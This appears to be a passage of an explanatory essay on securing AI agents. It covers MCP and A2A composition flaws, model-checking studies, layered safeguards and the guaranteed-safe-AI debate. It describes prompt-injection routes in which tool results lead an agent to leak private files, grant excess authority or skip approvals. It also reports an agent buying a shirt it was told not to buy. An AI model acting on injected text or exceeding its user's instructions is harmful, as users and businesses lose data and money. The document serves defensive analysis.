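| 3 | The agent sends the contents to an outside address through the web server | Contacting web addresses is its job |

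Each message is valid and each server does what its developer intended. Snyk's advice to fix bugs in the servers and isolate them from the rest of the computer is still good, but neither server can detect this leak by itself. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) gives a similar example in which one tool reads files and another sends email.

AgentThread models such a case by combining the steps of both parts and adding bridge steps, which carry information from one part to the other. In this example, the bridge is the agent's context, which is the language model's input text. Each bridge step requires a permission, so the counterexample shows which permissions made the leak possible, here access to files and to the network.

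As in the refund model, the agent's decision is a nondeterministic choice. The counterexample therefore shows that the protocol does nothing to prevent the leak, but not how often a real agent would be tricked.

### Why proofs of the parts do not cover the whole

Suppose engineers have proved one property of each server:

- The web server never reads a private file.
- The file server never sends anything over the network.

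Both proven properties still hold when an agent uses the two servers together, even during the attack. But they don't guarantee what the user wants, which is that private files never leave the computer. With either server alone, the files stay there, because the web server doesn't read them and the file server doesn't send them. An agent with both can copy text from the file server to the web server, a step that neither proof covers.

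A proof of an invariant covers only the steps in the model, so engineers who add steps have to prove that the new ones preserve it too. Sometimes this is easy. If only the payment tool can change `paid`, connecting the agent to a web server adds no step that affects `paid ≤ 1`, and the shop still pays at most once. A guarantee about where information may travel is much harder to keep than one that depends on a single component, because any new tool can open another route.

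Zheng and Zhang point out that cryptographers have studied for years how two protocols that are each secure on their own can be insecure together. With agents, a sentence of ordinary language can link the two protocols.

### Thirty failures in eight combinations

Zheng and colleagues modeled eight combinations, each with two parts, and checked 43 security obligations, the properties that they think each combination should have. TLC found counterexamples to 30:

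| Combination | Obligations | Counterexamples | Tested on real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | No |
| Two chained MCP servers | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | No |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | No |
| Two A2A systems | 4 | 2 | No |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Partly |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | No |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | No |

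The six combinations that Zheng and colleagues did not test on real software account for 21 of the 30 counterexamples. For MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, they ran the attack in one test and examined the code in the other four.

When a system combines MCP and A2A, an MCP tool result can contain an injected instruction that leads a coordinating agent to give another agent more authority than that agent should have. Neither protocol's logs record the whole sequence, because the coordinating agent belongs to neither protocol.

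In other combinations, one protocol requires the user's approval for an operation and the other doesn't, so an agent can avoid the approval by using the second protocol. A shop would have this problem if its payment tool required a manager's approval for large refunds but an older connection to the same payment provider did not.

Combining another protocol with ANP lets agents verify each other's identities and encrypt their messages, but a verified sender can still pass on an injected instruction in an encrypted message.

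The figure of 30 out of 43 depends heavily on what the researchers decided to check, so it isn't a failure rate for agent systems. The March 2026 paper on AgentRFC, an earlier version of this work, covered five of the eight combinations and reported violations of 20 out of 21 invariants. For the same five, the later paper lists 20 counterexamples to 29 obligations. The rate fell from 95% to 69% because there were eight more obligations but the same number of failures. The later paper includes 12 obligations that act as controls, such as checking that a bridge can't create its own login credentials, and these probably explain much of the difference.

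The results also depend on which documents the researchers read. The earlier paper calls ANP the "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and describes its specification as the least mature in the study. The later one calls it the Agent Network Protocol and finds that it has the strongest built-in security of the five. The researchers probably used different source documents, a difference that model checking could not have revealed.

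### Controls without an owner

Zheng and colleagues also examined who is responsible for each security control, using 35 records from four of the protocols. They found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification makes someone responsible for the control, but the library has no mechanism to enforce it. Only one control, ANP's identity check, has both a responsible party and a working mechanism. None of the protocols makes anyone responsible for security where two services meet.

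This makes a leak like the one with two servers hard to report and fix. The web server's developer can say it fetched a page as requested, the file server's developer can say it read a permitted file, and the host's developer can say the user chose to install both. Zheng and colleagues mention a real dispute over how MCP connects to programs on the user's own computer. MCP's maintainers treated the reported behaviour as intended, but products that used MCP still had to add protections.

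The official Ruby library passes all of the project's conformance tests, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, but such tests can't check for a rule that isn't in the specification.

MCP's maintainers agree that combinations are the main problem. In a March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they describe risk as a property of the whole session, not of any single server. They cite programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The shop's support agent could easily meet all three, because it reads order records, receives messages from strangers and sends replies.

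The maintainers also discuss tool annotations, labels that indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or contacts the outside world. A host could use them to require approval before anything leaves a session that contains untrusted text. But a dishonest server can label a tool as read-only and have it delete files, so the maintainers advise using annotations only as hints. Guarantees should come from controls such as network restrictions or sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the computer.

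The company that connects the services is best placed to apply such controls, because it knows which services the agent can use together. The shop could use code to limit the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders. A customer who plants an instruction in a note could then obtain only their own records.

### Agents that follow every A2A rule

In their analysis of A2A, published in September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues looked for attacks that still work when everyone, including the attacker, obeys every "must" and "should" and switches on every optional safeguard. This assumption rules out an objection that could be raised against AgentThread, that many of its findings would disappear if developers followed the recommendations.

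A2ABreak used language models to extract 929 statements from version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification and condense them into a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. In five runs, it proposed 17 vulnerabilities and then rejected one itself. Three of the researchers who built it reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, removed one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevent the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, working from the specification without such a model, suggested nine attacks, and none passed the same verification.

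The confirmed share was 73.3%, which is good for a process that costs about $41 a run and needs 15 minutes or less of human review per finding. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines this share with the proportion of real vulnerabilities found. With a confirmed share of 73.3%, the F1 score reaches 84.6% only if the system missed nothing. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's vulnerabilities, so the score is little help in estimating how many remain.

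They describe three of the findings in detail:

- **Conversations have no owner.** A2A groups related tasks under a conversation identifier but does not restrict who may use it. Another logged-in client that learned the identifier could join the shop's conversation with the courier's agent and receive answers based on it.
- **The original user's identity gets lost.** Suppose the support agent passes a task to the courier's agent, which passes it to an insurer's agent. If the insurer's agent asks for a login, the request comes back through the chain without showing who needs it or why. A dishonest agent in the middle could collect the credentials.
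- **Agents describe their own skills.** An agent can claim to be an expert in damage claims, receive confidential data and return an invented assessment without breaking a rule.

Lotfi and colleagues checked these three with model checkers, using Alloy for the first and third and TLA+ for the second. Each model produced a counterexample even with A2A's existing protections in place, and adding the proposed fix removed it. The other eight findings rest on the extracted model and the reviewers' judgment.

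These results seem to contradict AgentThread, which gave A2A a pass for both identity and the reliability of agents' descriptions. The studies used different versions of A2A and also seem to have checked different properties. AgentRFC, where these checks originated, requires a cryptographic link between a description and the agent that published it, which a signed agent card provides. Lotfi and colleagues checked whether the description is true, which a signature can't establish. Similarly, each agent in a chain can correctly identify the agent that contacted it without the last one knowing which customer started the request. The meaning of a "pass" for identity therefore depends on which of these properties the researchers checked.

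Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could vouch for an agent's skills. This would help the shop avoid an impostor, but they acknowledge that it would not guarantee how the agent behaves once it has the task.

### What has changed since these studies

Lotfi and colleagues reported the problems with conversations and lost identities to A2A's maintainers. The project's steering committee is working with the researchers on changes to the specification.

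MCP released a new specification on July 28, 2026, after AgentThread's analysis. The new version removed sessions from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). This rules out one of AgentThread's counterexamples, in which a client closed a session while its credentials remained valid. Credentials that last too long could still be a problem, so someone would need to write a new invariant and check it against the new design. The release also tightened login rules, for example by forbidding clients from reusing one login service's credentials with another.

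Other findings still apply to the text of the specification. It requires servers to sanitize their outputs without specifying how, and it only recommends that clients use confirmation and logging. The test results are less certain, because Zheng and colleagues used version 1.26.0 of MCP's library and version 0.3.25 of A2A's. Anyone who relies on those results should repeat the tests on the versions they use.

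The August 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap prioritizes agents' identities, including ways for an agent to pass narrower permissions to another agent, which could address part of the delegation problem. It also includes plans for better conformance for the libraries and a "composition review", but the review concerns how well MCP's own messaging features work together. None of the roadmap's five priorities covers the safety of combining several servers in one session.

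GitHub and OpenAI have proposed annotations for trust and sensitivity, which could help a host recognize dangerous combinations. In spring 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of proposals still described the proposal as a draft, and it was undecided whether a tool's responses should carry labels as well as the tool itself. Labeling responses would help the shop, because the same lookup tool can return both a harmless price and a note from a stranger. The next Model Context Protocol specification is due on March 30, 2027. Until then, companies that combine servers will have to set and enforce their own rules for what may pass between them.

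## Dividing the work among proofs, tests, runtime checks, evaluations and people

The online shop must set such rules for its own refund workflow, and no single safeguard can enforce them all. The table assigns each requirement to the safeguards that can check or enforce it.

| Requirement | Main safeguards | Evidence they produce | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order receives two payments | Protocol-level proof of `check_and_pay` | A result for every run of the model | The model omits a way to pay, such as a manager's manual refund |
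| No refund exceeds the limit | Policy gate, or a check inside the payment tool | A log of each call, the rule and the verdict | Somebody wrote the rule wrongly, or the agent supplied the figures |
| The code follows the design | Conformance checking, or a refinement proof | Test runs that match the specification, or a proof about the code | The tests miss a rare timing, or the specification omits a feature |
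| The agent judges damage claims correctly | Evaluation on past cases, and human review | An error rate with a margin of error | The answer key is wrong, or customers change their behaviour |
| Instructions in customers' text have no effect | Narrow permissions, and tests with planted instructions | A list of what a deceived agent could do, and the share of attacks that worked | A new tool gives the agent more access, or an attacker finds new wording |
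| The shop recovers wrong payments | Delayed payment, audit records and compensation | A trail from the request to the payment | The money has gone, or nobody agreed to cover the loss |

No safeguard in the fifth row can guarantee that a language model won't follow a planted instruction, but narrow permissions limit the damage if it does. For example, if the payment tool never refunds more than the price paid, a planted instruction could get a customer a forbidden refund, but no more than that price.

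An evaluation gives much weaker evidence than a proof, but the shop can calculate how weak. Suppose it tests the agent on 300 past damage claims and finds no mistakes. An agent that gets one claim in a hundred wrong would pass that test about 5% of the time, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. The clean result therefore does not rule out about 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims. Even this estimate holds only if future claims resemble past ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver's help. That record may stop predicting the car's safety if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Future claims may likewise differ from past ones if customers learn which photographs the agent accepts.

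### Ten thousand requests

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop receives 10,000 refund requests. Its agent makes 400 wrong decisions, all of them approvals of refunds that the policy forbids, and the race between the agent and the dispute process causes double payments on five other orders.

| Safeguard added | Double payments left | Wrong approvals left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 400 |
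| Proof, with code that follows the design | 0 | 400 |
| Policy gate, which stops 240 wrong approvals | 0 | 160 |
| Human review of half the remaining requests, which catches 60 | 0 | 100 |

The proof removes five of 405 errors, or about 1.2%. That is a small share, but the five come from an ordinary period. If the payment provider slowed down one afternoon and lengthened the delay between the check and the payment, the same race could pay hundreds of orders twice. The proof rules out those double payments too, as long as the code follows the design.

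The gate stops approvals that break a condition that code can check, such as the 30-day deadline. Real gates vary a lot in quality, as the airline gates on τ-bench did. The table omits the errors a gate adds if it also blocks legitimate refunds. It also omits wrongful denials, which a gate can't correct because a denial involves no payment call to check. To find them, the shop has to sample denied requests or wait for customers to complain.

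Human review takes a lot of work here because the remaining errors are rare. There are 160 wrong approvals among the 9,760 requests, so reviewers who read a random half read 4,880 requests and encounter 80 wrong approvals. They catch 60 and miss 20, and the other 80 are in the half that nobody reads.

### When two layers miss the same cases

The share of errors that gets past both layers is:

```
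missed by both = (share the gate misses)
                 × (share of those that review misses)
               = 0.40 × 0.625
               = 0.25
```

Review misses 62.5% of errors because people skip half the requests and overlook a quarter of the errors in the rest. A quarter of 400 is 100, which matches the table.

The second factor has to be measured on cases that the gate missed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that failure rates multiply only if the failures are independent. If two checks each miss one error in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they miss about one in a hundred. If they miss the same errors, together they still miss one in ten.

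Suppose the shop tested its reviewers on all 400 wrong approvals before it installed the gate, and they caught 300, or 75%. They caught all 240 of the easy ones, where the request was late or the amount was too high, but only 60 (37.5%) of the 160 that depended on a customer's false story. The gate now removes the easy cases and leaves the reviewers with the hard ones.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch after the gate | Caught, of the 80 they read | Wrong approvals left |
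|---|---|---|
| 75%, as the trial suggested | 60 | 100 |
| 37.5%, their rate on hard cases | 30 | 130 |
| None, if they read only the agent's summary of the story | 0 | 160 |

In the second row, the shop had measured both layers correctly and still underestimated the errors by 30. It should have tested the reviewers on cases that had passed the gate. It could also give them evidence that the agent lacked, such as a warehouse employee's inspection of the returned kettle, instead of the same photograph.

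Proofs and tests can miss the same cases. An engineer who leaves manual refunds out of the formal model will probably not think to test them either.

### Human approval and model-based graders

People tend to accept a machine's suggestions, especially when it is usually right. This is called automation bias. In the example, only one in 61 of the requests reviewers read is a wrong approval, so a reviewer who always agreed with the agent would be right 98.4% of the time. The shop therefore can't detect automation bias from its reviewers' overall accuracy. It would have to insert approvals it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

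Human approval can also shift blame without preventing errors. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Chandler Fang, founder of the startup T54, as saying that the financial system can handle agents' transactions only by passing all liability back to a human. A reviewer who has a few seconds per refund may be held responsible for a decision that nobody really checked.

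A language model can grade every request, which would take people too long. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a grader flags 90% of wrong approvals and 5% of correct decisions. After the gate, it would flag 144 of the 160 wrong approvals and 480 of the other 9,600 requests. If people read only those 624 requests and caught 75% of the wrong approvals among them, they would stop 108 and leave 52 of the original 160. Random review would leave about twice as many and require roughly eight times as much reading.

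However, a grader that reads the same false story as the agent may make the same mistake. If it flagged only 40 of the 160, people would catch 30, leaving 130 uncaught. The language-model judges in Amazon's comparison also approved some wrong answers, so the shop shouldn't assume its grader is reliable.

The share of requests that a grader flags is also a bad estimate of how many are wrong. Here it flags 6.4%, but only 1.6% are wrong. The shop can correct for this if it knows how often the grader is right:

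```
error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)
             / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)
           = (0.064 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)
           ≈ 0.016
```

Both rates have to come from cases that people have already judged, so the grader still depends on human work. The result is also sensitive to small mistakes in these rates. If the shop believed the false-alarm rate was 6%, it would estimate an error rate of about 0.5%.

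### Spending limits and delayed payments

A daily spending limit caps the loss even when every judgment about refunds is wrong. A limit of 500 dollars per refund isn't enough, because an agent can make many refunds. If the agent may refund at most 5,000 dollars a day and someone notices a problem within three days, the shop loses at most 15,000 dollars.

The software has to check and update the total in one step, as `check_and_pay` does for a single order, and a protocol-level proof can cover this rule too. But a dishonest customer or a busy day could use up the total and leave honest customers waiting.

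The store also has to enforce the limit when it takes payment. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The store's software accepts the order because the user authorized the agent's access weeks earlier. Only the company that provides the agent has a record of the instruction not to buy.

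Delaying a payment makes it easier to reverse. The shop could hold each refund for a day, or until the courier scans the returned kettle, and cancel it if a reviewer finds a problem. After the bank has paid the customer, the shop may need the customer's cooperation to get the money back. The delay makes honest customers wait longer. It also adds a race, because the payment might go out just as the reviewer cancels it. The system has to choose between releasing and cancelling in a single step, and engineers should add that step to the model.

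### Audit records across several companies

In Luitel's example, three accurate records do not settle the dispute. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but none of them links the charge to the instruction. The shop could face the same problem if its agent, the courier's agent and the payment provider keep separate logs.

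Luitel proposes that the agent provider turn the user's request into explicit limits, which the user approves before the agent starts. The provider signs a record that ties those limits to the account, the agent and the task. Every company stores the same short-lived task number with its records, and the retailer checks each purchase against the signed limits. The companies also keep their logs in a form that reveals later changes. This would help an investigator follow the task from start to finish, but an unaltered log can still be wrong, as CrewAI's record of a restored workflow was.

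Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) meets some of these requirements. It records the user's approved limits and what each participant received, but it doesn't specify who bears a loss. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would generally require agents acting for consumers to keep real-time records. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require companies to link their records to one another. The US standards institute NIST is working on how agents should prove their authority, but its February 2026 draft leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

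### Compensation for the remaining losses

Lichtenberg describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, including T54. Under the standard, an escrow account holds the agent provider's fee until someone verifies the work. The provider posts collateral before its agent can use a customer's money. An underwriter may also charge a premium and promise to repay the customer if the agent fails. The researchers consider escrow enough for work such as writing a report, but recommend underwriting when an agent has to spend money before anyone can check the result.

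Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research says this makes user protection "deterministic, not probabilistic". That is true only after somebody has established that the agent failed. Code can establish this when an agent exceeds a spending limit. But when the dispute is about a refund for a kettle that may have been defective, the underwriter has to decide whether it was, which the shop already found difficult.

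The price is also hard to set. If each of the 100 remaining wrong refunds costs 60 dollars, the expected loss is 6,000 dollars, or 60 cents per request, before the underwriter's costs and profit. But a new version of the model might approve refunds based on a false story that the old version rejected, and every shop using it could lose money in the same week. An underwriter can't spread that risk among its customers as it could with unrelated accidents. The researchers acknowledge that accurate pricing will be the main bottleneck.

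A tribunal made Air Canada compensate Moffatt for what the airline's own chatbot said, so Lichtenberg goes too far in writing that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses money. Responsibility is less clear when a person's own agent, supplied by another company, makes a bad purchase. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI, including liability and redress, and independent verification of safety claims.

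### A proposal to prove effects in the world

This division of work leaves the physical world to tests and people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs to what an AI system does there, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the risk, that anyone can check.

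For the shop, the specification might be that at most 1% of the damage claims it pays are false. Suppose the world model assumes that at most 10% of claims are false, and that the agent accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. These numbers are also invented. The verifier can calculate the worst case:

```
false share of paid claims ≤ (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90)
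                           ≈ 0.6%
```

The guarantee holds for every combination within those ranges, so the shop doesn't need to know the exact figures. But if image generators make it easy to fake a photo of a broken kettle and 30% of claims become false, the share rises to about 2.3%. The calculation is still correct, but the rate of false claims is now outside the range it assumed.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, especially against people trying to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its protections within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

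### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal guarantees against the most serious threats won't arrive soon. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their guarantee covered bugs in the program but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

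Dickson's other objections concern what it would take to go further:

- **Models.** To predict whether a new virus would harm people, Dickson thinks scientists would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.
- **Data.** A simulation also needs an accurate starting point. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.
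- **Help from AI.** AI is likely to help with proofs, but Dickson sees little evidence that it will soon solve the harder problems of modelling and specification.
- **Identity.** Even with a valid proof, a user can't easily tell whether it describes the machine or chatbot they are using.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to what advocates propose. Dickson says advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm, and the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues does allow bounds on risk.

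Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers objections about models and data by arguing that a world model has to be true but not exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists could check whether any pair of viral and human cell-surface proteins would let the virus in, without simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the full system is beyond current capabilities. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds is much more pessimistic and thinks that proofs about DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

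An overly cautious assumption can also make a guarantee useless. If the shop assumed that anywhere from none to all of its damage claims were false, the model would certainly be true, but the verifier could prove nothing useful about the claims it pays. The disagreement is about whether scientists can find ranges that contain the true value and are still narrow enough to be useful. The answer will differ from one field to another.

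Ammann would add a runtime monitor that compares the real world with the model and switches to a more cautious system when they differ. This is useful even with a proof, because a proof about a model applies to the real world only while the two match, and a monitor can check whether they still do. A commenter on Ammann's reply calls monitoring an excellent idea but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The commenter is right, though, that safety then depends on the monitor detecting a mismatch soon enough. For the shop, a monitor could count false claims only after someone had inspected the returned goods.

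For identity, Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson's doubts about help from AI have only partly held up. Models now write proofs far more cheaply than people do, which Dickson largely expected. They also write specifications, but the swapped inputs in Philipp's SSH code show that a complete set of proofs can miss a serious error.

Ammann also concedes that the approach suits well-understood fields such as electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on individual people's behavior. Another commenter asks how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, and Ammann's reply to the critics does not include one. The shop's hardest cases involve a customer telling a story to a chatbot, so guaranteed safe AI currently offers little help with them.

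### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. Its original aims were to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

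In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialized AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, although existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was based on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which had turned out to be false.

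In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity first. By early December it was backing eight projects with £22 million. Their work includes containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a call for further proposals, requires teams to state their assumptions, and a separate group will attack each verified system.

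This is close to what Dickson thought formal verification could achieve, since software is much easier to describe exactly than a virus or a customer. But ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and it still hopes to extend the methods to energy grids and supply chains. Success in cybersecurity would therefore not settle the dispute about the physical world.

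The revised thesis also gives people a larger role than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. To help them, the programme is funding tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions. The programme ends in late 2027, and its list of open problems still includes how to assure an outsider that a proof describes the system in front of them, which was one of Dickson's objections.
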